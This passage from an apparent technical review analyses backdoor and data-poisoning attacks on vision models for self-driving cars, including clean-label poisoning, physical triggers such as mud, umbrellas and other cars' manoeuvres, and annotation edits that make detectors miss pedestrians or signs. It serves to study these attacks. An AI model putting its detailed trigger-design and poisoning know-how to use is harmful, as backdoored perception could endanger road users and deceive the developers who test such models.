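Their attacker ran the whole training process and so had little need to limit the number of poisoned images. In the digit experiments, they reported success with 10% of the training set poisoned. Later that year, Chen, Liu and colleagues studied a much weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). This attacker could add a few images to the training set but knew neither the model nor the rest of the data. They attacked face recognition models with about 600,000 training images. Five poisoned images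 were enough to make a model identify one particular picture, and close variants of it, as a person of the attacker's choice. With about 50 poisoned images (0.008%), a pattern that worked on many different faces had a success rate above 90%. They also used physical triggers, including a pair of ordinary reading glasses, and found that a different pair did not activate the backdoor.

### Poisoned images with correct labels

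Mislabelled images are easy to recognise once somebody looks at them. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) poisoned 100 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, using the usual method of wrong labels. They then trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the suspect set by loss. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss, so a reviewer could have found the attack in an afternoon by inspecting those 300.

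A clean-label attacker instead adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. This hardly works on its own. Even when Turner and colleagues altered a quarter of a class's images, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The model already classifies these images correctly, so training on them changes the trigger's weight very little. In the logistic example, a speed limit sign already scores around −4 for "stop", so the gradient on $v$ is about 0.018, 55 times smaller than the 0.982 for a mislabelled stop sign.

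Turner and colleagues therefore made the true content harder to learn. One method used a generative model to blend each image slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, changed pixels slightly so that a separately trained classifier would misclassify the image. People still see a bird labelled "bird", but the label is harder for the network to fit from the bird alone. The loss stays high, so gradient descent keeps strengthening the trigger feature until that feature accounts for the label. In the logistic example, raising the altered image's score from −4 to 0 would make the push on $v$ about 28 times stronger.

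The researchers tested this explanation by tracking the loss on the poisoned training images with the trigger removed. It stayed high throughout training, although the model fitted the same images well with the trigger present. They also found that a little random noise helped the attack, but heavy noise spoiled it by leaving the images with no recognisable content. The model could then have learned to follow the trigger only when the image showed nothing else, whereas in a real attack the trigger has to override a clear picture of something else.

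The better method exceeded 50% success on half of the classes with 75 altered images, 0.15% of the training set. Adding only the trigger to correctly labelled images was ineffective with fewer than 300 images. Mislabelling was still more efficient, since 75 mislabelled images created a very effective backdoor in the same experiments.

Later work has reduced what an attacker needs. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived a faint trigger from general statistics of natural photographs, without training a model or looking at the victim's data. Altering 20 images, 0.04% of CIFAR-10, gave an attack success rate of up to 95.72%. On a 100-class version of the larger ImageNet collection, altering 520 images gave over 83%. Those images were only 0.4% of the dataset, but they all had to come from the target class, which has roughly 1,300 images, so the attacker altered about 40%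 of that class. A company that supplies all of a developer's images of one kind of sign could do that, but an outsider who controls a few web addresses probably could not.

An attacker can also hide the trigger from reviewers by exploiting how software shrinks images before training, as researchers have done against lane detection.

### What control of training adds

An attacker who only supplies data can't control how heavily training weighs the poisoned images, how long training runs, or how the images are processed beforehand. The poisoned examples also stay in the dataset, so anyone who keeps a copy has evidence of the attack. An attacker who runs the training can change the loss function, as the BadDet+ attack on object detectors does by adding a term, and can keep adjusting the model until it passes its tests.

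*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) used this control to plant a backdoor in a vision encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into features. The backdoor was designed to stay inactive until a customer fine-tuned the encoder. One loss term trained the backdoor, while others kept the encoder accurate and its weights close to the original. In a final stage, the researchers trained the encoder to stop responding to the trigger without fully erasing the backdoor. A customer who tried the right trigger on the delivered encoder would probably have seen nothing wrong.

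*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious trainer can put a backdoor in a model that still looks exactly like an honest one. Verifying every training step doesn't help if the attacker controls the random numbers used. But this backdoor works through tiny changes to each input, which only someone with a secret key can compute. That suits an attacker who can edit image files better than one who has to put an object in front of a camera.

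### What decides whether a backdoor takes hold

In recent experiments on vision models, the poisoning rate needed to install a trigger ranged from well under 1% to about 10%. *CIS-BA* (2025) attacked the object detector YOLOv3, using a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger. The attack success rate rose with the poisoning rate and levelled off above 0.9% poisoning, with no visible effect on detection in clean images. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), several image triggers worked poorly on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, when 1% of its training examples were poisoned. At about 5% they all worked reliably, though some made the model's ordinary answers less dependable. Karayalçin and colleagues found that attacks on some vision transformers succeeded only 40–70% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%.

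The balance of the dataset can also affect how many examples an attacker must poison. *RPP* (2026) reports attack success above 95% with 0.3% of the examples poisoned when some classes had far more images than others. Driving footage is very unbalanced, with many more cars than wheelchairs, so poisoning rates from balanced benchmark datasets may overstate what an attacker would need.

Rarity of the trigger matters because honest images that contain it work against the attacker. Suppose $m$ stop signs with the trigger have the attacker's annotation and $c$ have the correct one. In the logistic example without weight decay, $v$ settles where the two groups' pushes cancel:

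$$m\,p=c\,(1-p)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=\frac{c}{m+c}$$

With 100 poisoned and 25 correctly labeled images containing the trigger, the model gives "stop" a probability of 20% and the backdoor works. With 100 of each, the probability rises to 50%, and the backdoor is as likely to fail as to work. An annotator who uses an object already in the footage as the trigger therefore has to mislabel most of the relevant images that contain it, and any that a colleague labels correctly weaken the attack.

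A larger or more vivid trigger is usually easier to learn. In *RPP*, every attack performed poorly when the researchers shrank the trigger without adding poisoned images. When Turner and colleagues made their trigger fainter, 75 poisoned images were no longer enough, but 300 still were. However, Flynn and colleagues proved that, for simple classifiers, a trigger can be too strong in training if the trigger used later has a fixed strength. Suppose the poisoned images contained a trigger of strength $z=5$. A weight of only −1.6 would then bring the stop sign's score to −4, and training would barely change the weight further. On the road, where the trigger has strength 1, the score would fall only to 2.4, and the model would still classify the sign as a stop sign with 92% probability. The researchers also saw the attack's success rise and then fall as the training trigger got stronger in a deep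 network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. They found that the attack worked best when the trigger changed the images in a way that clean images rarely vary, which is close to having a spare input.

The model needs enough capacity to learn the extra rule. Manoj and Blum define memorisation capacity as, roughly, the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs a model can label arbitrarily while still classifying all ordinary inputs correctly. If it is zero, a backdoor of the kind they study is impossible, and they give examples of learning problems where it is zero. Modern vision networks have plenty of capacity, but the smaller ones can still be harder to poison. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), poisoning 1% of the data failed on two small vision transformers, and the researchers had to raise the rate to 10%.

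The attack's success also depends on the model's architecture. *IU* (2026) reports lower success on a vision transformer than on convolutional networks at the same poisoning rates, though the attack still worked 75.4% of the time on the transformer with 0.62% of the images poisoned. The researchers had generated the trigger with a convolutional network, which probably explains part of the gap.

Developers routinely augment their training images by cropping, flipping and otherwise varying them. This can remove a trigger before the model sees it, but it is a poor defence against an attacker who expects it. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, random crops and flips made a trigger in one corner of the image essentially useless. When they redesigned the trigger to survive both operations, augmentation increased the attack's success rate. They suspected that the varied images were harder to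 learn, which made the trigger more useful to the model.

### Fine-tuning on clean images

In the logistic example, a backdoor should survive any amount of further training on clean images, because they all have $z=0$ and only weight decay would move $v$. In a deep network, however, fine-tuning can overwrite the trigger feature and neighbouring features, either by accident or because developers are trying to remove a backdoor. How much of the backdoor survives depends largely on which layers the customer retrains and whether the attacker prepared for fine-tuning.

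Gu and colleagues simulated a customer who took a backdoored US sign network and retrained only its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A network that started from weights without the backdoor scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on triggered ones. The backdoor had survived retraining, but it now lowered accuracy generally instead of causing one chosen mistake. When the researchers amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger before handing over the network, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

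Retraining every layer weakens a backdoor much more. Jin and colleagues cite one earlier attack whose success rate drops from 99% to 0% after such retraining, and they measured rates of 1–3% for some others. Their own method prepares for full fine-tuning by simulating it in advance. In one test, they poisoned an encoder using one collection of aerial photographs, then fine-tuned the whole encoder on a different, clean collection, as a customer might. The trigger then changed the answer to "parking lot" for 87% of the images of other things, compared with 18% for the best earlier targeted attack. The gap was much smaller on microscope images of tissue, which had only two classes: 72% against 63%. The attacker also has to guess the customer's task and one of its classes, which would not be difficult for someone who supplies encoders to carmakers.

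Results from robotics support the same conclusion. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and users normally fine-tune them for their own robots. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes a backdoor placed only in the parts of such a model that fine-tuning barely changes. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor succeeded in 95.3% of simulated trials on one benchmark, compared with 31.7% for an earlier attack, and in 79.8% of trials on real robots. Even backdoors installed by ordinary data poisoning can survive fine-tuning. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), the attacker poisoned 1% of the training data, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 steps of clean fine-tuning and to 73.4% after 5,000. The robot's success rate at its normal tasks also fell by five percentage points over those 5,000 steps, so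 general damage to the model may explain some of the backdoor's decline.

Training a new model from fresh weights works better. In distillation, a developer trains the new model to reproduce the old model's outputs on a set of images. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* reports that when all these images were clean, conventional backdoors that worked almost perfectly in the old model nearly vanished from the new one. The new model's $v$ starts at 0, and clean images don't change it. The paper also describes an attack that uses patterns already found in ordinary images as the trigger, so that clean images transfer the backdoor. This attack stopped working when the researchers removed the target class from the distillation images.

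## Triggers that work on a real road

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers edited the trigger into image files for both training and testing. On a road, the attacker has to put a real object in front of a moving camera. The object looks different in every frame, so a model that learned one fixed pattern may not respond to it.

### From image file to camera

Distance has the simplest effect. An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$, seen by a camera whose focal length is $f$ pixels, is about

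$$w=\frac{fW}{Z}$$

pixels wide in the image. With $f=1{,}000$, a 20 cm sticker covers 4 pixels at 50 m and 40 pixels at 5 m. A car at 50 km/h closes that distance in just over three seconds, so a trigger that the model learned at one size matches only a moment of the approach. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, trained an object detector with a trigger of one size and then resized it in the test images. The attack success rate was 87% at the original size, about 70% at double the width and below 10% at a fifth of it.

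Viewing angle and motion also distort the trigger. A flat sticker seen from 60 degrees to one side looks half as wide. During an exposure of $\Delta t$, an object at sideways distance $X$ from a car moving at speed $v$ smears across roughly $fXv\,\Delta t/Z^{2}$ pixels. At 50 km/h, with a 10-millisecond exposure and a sign 3 m to the side, the smear grows from less than half a pixel at 30 m to 17 pixels at 5 m, so the trigger blurs as it gets larger in the image.

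Sunlight, shade and automatic exposure change a trigger's colour and contrast. Rain, dirt or another vehicle can hide part of it, and video compression tends to discard fine, low-contrast detail. The faint patterns that people reviewing image files are least likely to notice are therefore also among the least likely to remain visible in camera footage.

### Real stickers on real signs

The most direct comparison of digitally edited and physical triggers comes from traffic signs. For *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) filmed signs and vehicles from moving cars and drones, with real trigger objects in the scene. They concluded that the usual digital poisoning, which is effective against classifiers, did not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world.

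Doan and colleagues' method, Morph, adds pictures of objects with physical triggers to empty parts of the training scenes. In their videos, the trigger makes the detector report give-way and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. Their *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset* (2024) includes other clips in which the detector fails to detect stop signs.

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) later tested Morph and simpler attacks on four detectors. They trained the detectors with a blue square edited into street photographs, then tested them on edited photographs and on Doan and colleagues' images of signs with a real blue square. The table gives the share of triggered signs each detector missed under Morph and under an attack that only deletes the triggered sign's annotation.

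| Detector | Deletion, edited trigger (%) | Deletion, real trigger (%) | Morph, edited trigger (%) | Morph, real trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59.0 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 15.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.2 | 0.5 | 12.9 | 7.7 |
| DINO | 94.4 | 70.3 | 64.3 | 54.9 |
| YOLOv5 | 65.1 | 35.5 | 54.4 | 50.7 |

Deletion lost 24 to 45 points on the three detectors where it had worked at all. Morph never lost more than 10, but on DINO, deletion still beat it on real signs. Dunnett and colleagues' own attack, which also alters the training loss, lost 13 to 34 points.

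Attacks that changed the sign's class carried over much better. Plain relabelling succeeded on 93–97% of signs with the edited trigger and 80–94% with the real one, while Morph succeeded on 42–77% of real signs. These results fit poorly with Doan and colleagues' conclusion about digital poisoning. One possible reason is that Dunnett and colleagues scaled the trigger to each sign during training. They also counted an attack as successful when the detector reported the correct sign alongside the wrong one. Whether digital poisoning works on real signs therefore seems to depend heavily on the intended fault, the detector and how researchers count success.

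### Innocent but rare

A trigger has to look ordinary enough that nobody removes it or wonders why it is there, which favours common objects. A common object, though, would expose the backdoor in testing, as a red car would. Even if the trigger itself is rare, the model may respond to things that resemble it. The false activation rate measures this as the share of inputs without the trigger on which the planted behaviour nevertheless occurs:

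$$\text{false activation rate}=\Pr\big[f(x)\text{ shows the planted fault}\,\big|\,P(x)=0\big]$$

As before, $P(x)=1$ when image $x$ contains the trigger. If clean models also make the error being tested, such as missing a pedestrian, the tester has to subtract the clean model's rate of that error.

Even rare accidental activations add up over a fleet. Suppose test cars drive for 10,000 hours and pass 100 pedestrians an hour. A backdoor that fires without its trigger for one pedestrian in 10,000 would cause 100 extra misses. If the trigger also appeared by chance once every 1,000 hours, it would cause up to ten more. The false activation rate excludes those ten because the trigger was present, so an attacker needs both a low rate and a rare trigger. Engineers might still attribute all of these misses to ordinary errors.

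When everyday objects serve as triggers, they can activate a backdoor by accident. *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World*, an early study of such triggers, found that other objects unintentionally activated most of the backdoors. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) provides about 11,800 annotated frames in which ordinary T-shirts and hats serve as triggers that make a person's bounding box disappear. Such a T-shirt is inconspicuous, but anyone else who wears the same one also carries the trigger.

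*FIGhost* (2025) describes a trigger made with fluorescent ink on traffic signs, which lets the attacker choose when the attack happens. The marked sign can stay in place without setting off the backdoor every time a car passes.

### Mud and simulated weather

*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes BadLANE, an attack that uses innocent-looking mud as its trigger. Earlier attacks taught lane detectors to respond to a fixed pattern or to objects in fixed positions. BadLANE instead adds scattered brown pixels of varying shape and position, so that the model learns to respond to their colour and quantity. To prepare for changing weather, the researchers also trained a generator to make triggers that a lane detector represents internally much as it represents mud in sunlight, shadow, rain or snow. They simulated all of these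 conditions by editing images.

The study removed one component at a time to measure what each contributed. On LaneATT, one of the four lane detectors tested, a fixed brown square scored 71.3% when its position, shape, viewpoint or size changed, compared with 92.3% for the shapeless trigger. Adding the generator barely changed the 92.3% score, but it raised the score in simulated weather from 83.1% to 93.1%.

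Across all four detectors, BadLANE's attack success rate was on average 25.15 points higher than that of three attacks with fixed triggers. The gain was 61.2 points when the goal was to make the lanes disappear, 24.5 when it was to shift them sideways, 14.5 when it was to rotate them, and only 0.45 when it was to straighten them. Most lanes are already nearly straight, so in the last case even a model unaffected by the trigger gives roughly the output the attacker wants.

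The scores for the sideways shift also need care, because a score near 53% probably means that the attack failed completely. The score is the share of lane points that the model puts within 20 pixels of the attacker's intended positions. On one detector, a white square scored about 53% in every condition, including the one it was trained for, which suggests that it had planted no working backdoor. An earlier attack that used traffic cones as the trigger fell to about that level on LaneATT, from 94.2% in unchanged scenes to 51.4% in simulated sunlight. BadLANE still scored 92.0% in simulated sunlight. Lighting apparently matters more here than in the face recognition study, which found that lower image quality weakened most triggers but lighting did not.

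Zhang and colleagues then used a backdoored LaneATT model to steer a small robot car along a straight stretch of an indoor track. They made 20 runs for each combination of trigger and viewing conditions, 180 in all. The robot left its lane in 90–95% of runs with printed mud stickers on the track, 75–85% with a slightly dirty lens, and 5–10% with a clean track and lens.

Those last runs amount to four departures out of 60. They may be false activations or ordinary steering errors, and only the same test on a model without the backdoor could separate the two. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. Mud looks innocent as a trigger, but it is common on real roads, so a car with this backdoor would probably misbehave on the first wet farm road it came to.

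### One object from many sides

*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) accounts for distance by scaling the trigger to the attacked object. *DETOUR* also varies the trigger's position and viewpoint. Liu and colleagues photographed a mug from several sides and pasted the pictures into training images at different sizes and places, so that the detector would learn the mug itself rather than one picture of it.

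They tested six attack goals, such as making objects disappear or inventing new ones, with the trigger at 144 positions in each image. A conventional patch trigger succeeded 94.4% of the time at the position it was trained for, but only 20.5% on average across all positions. For the mug, the figures were 94.2% and 91.4%. Detection on clean images worsened only slightly for five of the goals, but mAP fell by 7.8 points for the sixth, which was to make the detector report random objects that weren't there.

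All of these tests used photographs with the mug pasted in, without motion blur or the lighting of the scene, so they address only part of the gap between edited images and a real road. The attack also assumes the attacker controls the whole training process. The researchers poisoned 30% or 70% of the images, depending on the goal, and a compromised annotator could hardly alter that many unnoticed.

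### Arrangements as triggers

The position of one object relative to another often stays the same when changing light alters their colour and texture. *CIS-BA* relies on this by using a person holding an umbrella overhead as its trigger. The top of the person's bounding box must lie within the height of the umbrella's box, and the umbrella's box must extend beyond the person's on both sides. Any person and any umbrella can form the trigger. The attacker doesn't alter any pixels, and only has to search the annotations for pairs that fit and then delete the person's box or relabel it, in this case as a stop sign. The rule matched 1,779 of 118,287 images.

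YOLOv3 makes its predictions on several grids of different resolutions. In a backdoored model, the response to the umbrella appeared on a coarser grid but not on the finest. The researchers say this is because each cell in the finest grid takes in too small an area to cover both the person and the umbrella. The model seems to have learned the combination of person and umbrella, as intended.

The backdoor was tested on nine videos from a phone in a fixed position. Six varied the lighting, the angle and the distance, from 1 to 17 m. Average success ranged from 98.8% to 99.7% across two detectors and two faults. In the other three videos, the umbrella moved in and out of the defined arrangement, and success fell slightly, to 95.4–98.0%. The false activation rate, measured on frames in which the arrangement didn't quite fit, averaged between 0.47% and 3.92%, but in one video YOLOv8 reported a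 stop sign in 10.99% of such frames. Most missed and false activations occurred when the umbrella was very close to the limits of the defined arrangement.

These rates don't account for rain, which is a larger problem for an attacker because a street full of people under umbrellas contains the real trigger many times. If the validation images resembled the training images, about 75 of the 5,000 would also have contained it. The overall mAP fell by less than one point, but a developer who checked the errors on people with umbrellas could have found the backdoor quickly.

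*Phantom* takes a related approach, with interactions between moving objects as the trigger, and reports that the attack remains effective in physical environments.

### The movements of other cars

A trigger can also be a relation between vehicles that changes over time. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the trigger is a manoeuvre by two other cars, such as overtaking the victim on both sides at once. The victim then turns sharply left or brakes.

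At each step, the simulator gives the agents in this study the car's own speed and heading, directions to the next waypoint, and lidar-like distances to surrounding vehicles within 50 m, but no camera images. The experiment shows that a driving policy can learn a trigger made of movements, but it did not test whether a camera model could recognise the same manoeuvre from pixels.

The agents learn by offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to drive from recorded situations, actions and rewards without driving during training. An attacker with access to the recordings adds drives that contain the manoeuvre, replaces the correct action with the dangerous one and gives it a high reward. To define the manoeuvre precisely, Chen and colleagues use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when. For $n$ cars the trigger has the form

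$$\Phi=\bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{F}_{[t_i^{s},\,t_i^{e}]}\big(\text{car } i \text{ is in region } R_i\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some moment in this time window", and $\bigwedge$ means the statement must hold for every car. Software scores how close a simulated drive comes to satisfying the formula.

With 10% of the data poisoned, one type of agent failed to reach its destination in all 100 test drives in which two cars overtook simultaneously, whether the routes were easy, medium or hard. Without this trigger, it failed in 0–33% of drives. A more complicated trigger, in which one car brakes while the other overtakes, worked 90% of the time on easy routes and 56% on hard ones.

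At first the agents also reacted to a single overtaking car, which looks much the same in the distance readings. The researchers therefore added near misses, manoeuvres that resemble the trigger, to the training data with the correct action. On the medium routes, this cut failures during near misses from 100% to 9% for the simultaneous manoeuvre. An agent without the backdoor failed in 23% of ordinary drives on those routes, so there is no sign of remaining false activation. However, the test used the same kinds of near misses as the training data, and other drivers may come close to the trigger in ways the data didn't cover.

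Chen and colleagues also searched for the manoeuvres in recordings of real American traffic. Simultaneous overtaking made up 0.13% of all passing events, which they consider rare enough for a trigger. That may be true for one car, but not for a fleet of 1,000. If each car drove for an hour a day and was passed by ten vehicles, the fleet would encounter the manoeuvre by chance about 13 times a day.

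### Frames and drives

The physical evidence is thinner than the success rates suggest.

| Attack | Test | Distance or speed | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morph | Videos of real signs and vehicles | Filmed from driving cars and flying drones | Detections in the recordings |
| BadLANE | 180 runs of a small robot car, 120 with a trigger | 1 km/h, indoors | Whether the robot left its lane |
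| *DETOUR* | Edited photographs | None | Detections in single images |
| *CIS-BA* | Nine videos, 17,100 frames | 1–17 m from a fixed camera | Detections in single frames |
| Trajectory trigger | 100 drives per setting | Simulation only | Whether the car completed its route |

*CIS-BA*'s 17,100 frames come from nine videos and amount to less than five minutes of footage at 60 frames a second. Because neighbouring frames are almost identical, the number of videos is a better measure of the amount of evidence than the number of frames. The videos also show only a few combinations of people and umbrellas.

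Per-frame scores also don't show how long each miss lasts, which matters because a car's software usually tracks objects across frames. Suppose the software ignores a pedestrian only after the detector has missed them for half a second, or 15 frames at 30 frames a second. If misses were independent, an attack that succeeds on 90% of frames would cause a miss that long in any given half-second only 21% of the time ($0.9^{15}$), while one that succeeds on 99% would do so 86% of the time. Real misses cluster, so long gaps are more likely than this calculation suggests, but researchers would have to report gap lengths to show how much more likely.

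The robot car avoids this problem because its own steering decided the result, but it drove very slowly. On a one-tenth scale track, 1 km/h would correspond to 10 km/h on a full-size road. At that speed, motion blur is slight and a car can stop within a few metres. None of these five attacks put a backdoored camera model in control of a full-size car at normal road speed, although researchers have tried the two-cone trigger for lane detection on vehicles.

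## Backdoors in object detectors

A sign classifier outputs one label per image, so a backdoor can only change that label. An object detector outputs a list of boxes, and a backdoor can add a box, delete one, move one or change its class. The attack can also succeed only partly, with the detector reporting the same sign as both a speed limit and a stop sign. Some published success rates include such cases as complete successes.

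### From thousands of candidates to a few boxes

Detectors make far more predictions than they output. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main designs. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN proposes regions that might contain an object of any class, then classifies each region and refines its box. A one-stage detector such as YOLO predicts boxes and classes directly across the whole image. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 20,000 candidates for the proposal stage of Faster R-CNN.

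Most candidates contain only road, sky or buildings, so a detector needs a way to reject them. Some detectors have a separate background class, while others treat a candidate as background if its scores for all the real classes are low. An attacker can exploit this by training the model to treat a real object as background.

To decide whether a predicted box belongs to an annotated object, developers measure their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

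$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}$$

Testers commonly accept a predicted box if its class is right and its intersection over union (IoU) with the object's true box is at least 0.5. If two boxes are 40 pixels square and one is shifted 10 pixels sideways, they share 30 × 40 pixels and together cover 50 × 40, so the IoU is 0.6. With a 20-pixel shift, it falls to 0.33.

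A detector usually predicts several boxes for the same object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the most confident box, deletes any box that overlaps it beyond a set IoU, and repeats this with the most confident remaining box. Detectors usually run NMS separately for each class, so two "stop" boxes on one sign become one, but a "stop" box and a "speed limit" box can both stay. DETR, a transformer-based detector, does not use NMS, as Liu and colleagues note. Neither does its descendant DINO, because training assigns only one prediction to each object.

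Duplicates can also lower mAP. For each class, testers gradually lower the confidence threshold and plot precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of objects the detector finds). Average precision is the area under that curve, and mAP is the mean over all classes. Extra wrong boxes lower precision, so mAP can fall sharply even if the detector finds every object. The mAP figures below are averaged over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. Unless stated otherwise, they come from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes.

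### Four goals and the annotations behind them

*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defines four goals for a backdoor in a detector. The attacker supplies poisoned images and annotations but has no access to the training process. For each goal, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and edits their annotated boxes to show the desired fault.

| Goal | Change to the annotations | Possible effect on a car |
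|---|---|---|
| Object generation | Add a box of the target class around the trigger | It brakes on a motorway for a person who isn't there |
| Regional misclassification | Change the class of the object with the trigger, but keep its box | It treats a stop sign as a speed limit sign and drives on |
| Global misclassification | Change the class of every object in the image, but keep the boxes | It brakes hard because everything around it appears to be a person |
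| Object disappearance | Delete the box of the object with the trigger | It drives into a person it didn't detect |

When the attacker deletes the box of a pedestrian with the trigger, the candidates on that pedestrian become examples of background, and training lowers their "person" scores. Pedestrians without the trigger keep their boxes, so the model can fit both groups only by responding to the trigger.

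Chan and colleagues tested all four goals with "person" as the target class. The table lists attack success rates on COCO, followed by the rates after they fine-tuned the same kind of backdoored detector on clean images from PASCAL VOC, a smaller dataset with 20 classes.

| Goal | Images poisoned | Faster R-CNN (%) | YOLOv3 (%) | Faster R-CNN, fine-tuned (%) | YOLOv3, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
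| Object generation | 10% | 95.4 | 95.8 | 93.8 | 92.1 |
| Regional misclassification | 30% | 62.8 | 59.4 | 18.1 | 17.6 |
| Global misclassification | 30% | 47.4 | 48.5 | 13.9 | 14.5 |
| Object disappearance | 20% | 80.0 | 57.4 | 63.0 | 50.9 |

Generation is the easiest goal because the model only has to recognise the trigger. For the other goals, the trigger must override the appearance of a real object. In global misclassification, that object may also be far from the trigger.

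The rates before and after fine-tuning come from different test images, so each drop is approximate, but the success rate for misclassification fell much more than the rates for the other goals. Chan and colleagues attribute this to classes that look different in the two collections. For instance, VOC's "tv" class includes computer monitors and laptops, while COCO's contains only televisions. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the detector label 38% of cars as persons, but only 5% of televisions. A carmaker's own images of cars probably resemble public ones fairly closely, so fine-tuning on them might remove less of the backdoor than fine-tuning did on average in these tests.

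Disappearance attacks also seem to need many examples of the target class. When the researchers targeted sheep instead of people, they could poison only 1% of the images, and the success rate was 37.2%. If so, people in a class with few examples, such as wheelchair users, would be harder to hide than ordinary pedestrians, although the lower poisoning rate alone may explain the sheep result.

In these tests, an object counted as "disappeared" if its confidence score fell below 0.5. The scores of people who disappeared averaged below 0.22, compared with more than 0.75 without the trigger. A car that kept low-confidence detections for its tracking software would therefore recover few of these people. The trigger made clean detectors miss fewer than 5% of people, so it wasn't simply covering them up.

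### Hiding any object

BadDet's disappearance attack hides objects of one chosen class. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) removed that restriction in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*. They put a white patch on randomly chosen objects of all classes and set the width and height of their annotated boxes to zero. Reviewers might overlook the change, but the zero-size boxes remain in the annotation file, where a simple script could find them.

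With 5% of the data poisoned, three detectors scored between 7.7 and 13.5 mAP on triggered images, compared with 35.2 to 39.2 for clean detectors. On clean images, the backdoor lowered mAP by at most one point. The researchers also stuck a printed patch on a pair of scissors and a mobile phone, and published camera images in which the detector missed both. They gave no success rate for this test.

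*Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) poisons training images without changing their annotations. A YOLO model estimates how likely each part of an image is to contain an object, and training pushes that estimate towards zero wherever there is no annotated box. The attack scatters triggers over the backgrounds of training images, so the model learns to treat the trigger as background. When the trigger later appears on a pedestrian, the estimate falls and the pedestrian's box disappears. To generate false objects, the attack instead places the trigger on real objects of the target class, so the model learns to report an object wherever the trigger appears.

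The disappearance attack succeeded on 93.5% of objects with YOLOv3, 85.9% with YOLOv8, 77.0% with Faster R-CNN and 50.7% with DETR. The researchers poisoned 10% of the images for the two YOLO models, but every image for the other two. At a 1% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded on only 43.9% of objects with YOLOv3.

The generation attack succeeded 92–99% of the time with 0.16% of the images poisoned. But the target class was "hair dryer", and the poisoned images were all the images that contained one. The result may not carry over to the class "person", since people appear in a large share of street photographs.

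Clean-label attacks barely work on classifiers unless the attacker also makes the image harder to learn, but Cheng and colleagues' attacks on detectors worked without this step. Their disappearance attack already worked well after one pass through the training data, perhaps because the trigger and plain backgrounds such as sky and brick walls are equally easy to learn. Without further training, the backdoored model also responded to triggers edited into BDD100K, a collection of driving images, where disappearance succeeded 97.5% of the time and generation 91.2%.

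### The whole scene at once

Most of these attacks cause errors only near the trigger. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2024) introduces two backdoors that disable a detector across the entire image, wherever the trigger appears. The attacker controls the training process and changes the loss instead of the annotations.

Sponge makes the detector output many false boxes. Its loss rewards the model for finding objects everywhere in a triggered image and for being confident about them. It also makes the boxes small, so that fewer overlap enough for NMS to delete them. Blinding suppresses detections by training the model to treat all regions of a triggered image as background and to spread its class scores evenly.

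On triggered COCO images, Sponge reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 33.2 to 0.4 and that of YOLOv5 from 32.6 to 2.1. Blinding reduced these scores to 6.6 and 8.5, respectively. On clean images, neither backdoor lowered mAP by more than 1.6 points.

Sponge also slows the detector, because NMS has to compare many more boxes. On a fast graphics card, YOLOv5 took 114 milliseconds per triggered image instead of 5. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.6 m in that time instead of 7 cm. The delay alone would rarely cause a crash at that speed, but a car could brake suddenly for the false obstacles. On an ordinary processor, the same model took 691 milliseconds, long enough for the car to travel almost 10 m.

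A car might detect a scene-wide fault more easily than one missing pedestrian, since a street full of vehicles doesn't normally empty between two frames. Finding the backdoor by inspecting the model beforehand is harder. Wang and colleagues report that existing scanners fail on these attacks, partly because they search for a trigger that affects one class or one place.

For a physical test, Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained the detector on many generated variations of a basketball, then showed it a real one. The attack's average success rate was 76.3% across viewing angles and 75.0% across distances from 1 to 5 m. With one fixed picture of a basketball as the trigger, the averages were 47.9% and 37.6%. But the real ball triggered the backdoor in only 40.5% of frames in the farthest distance group, and a car on a main road has to detect obstacles many times farther away.

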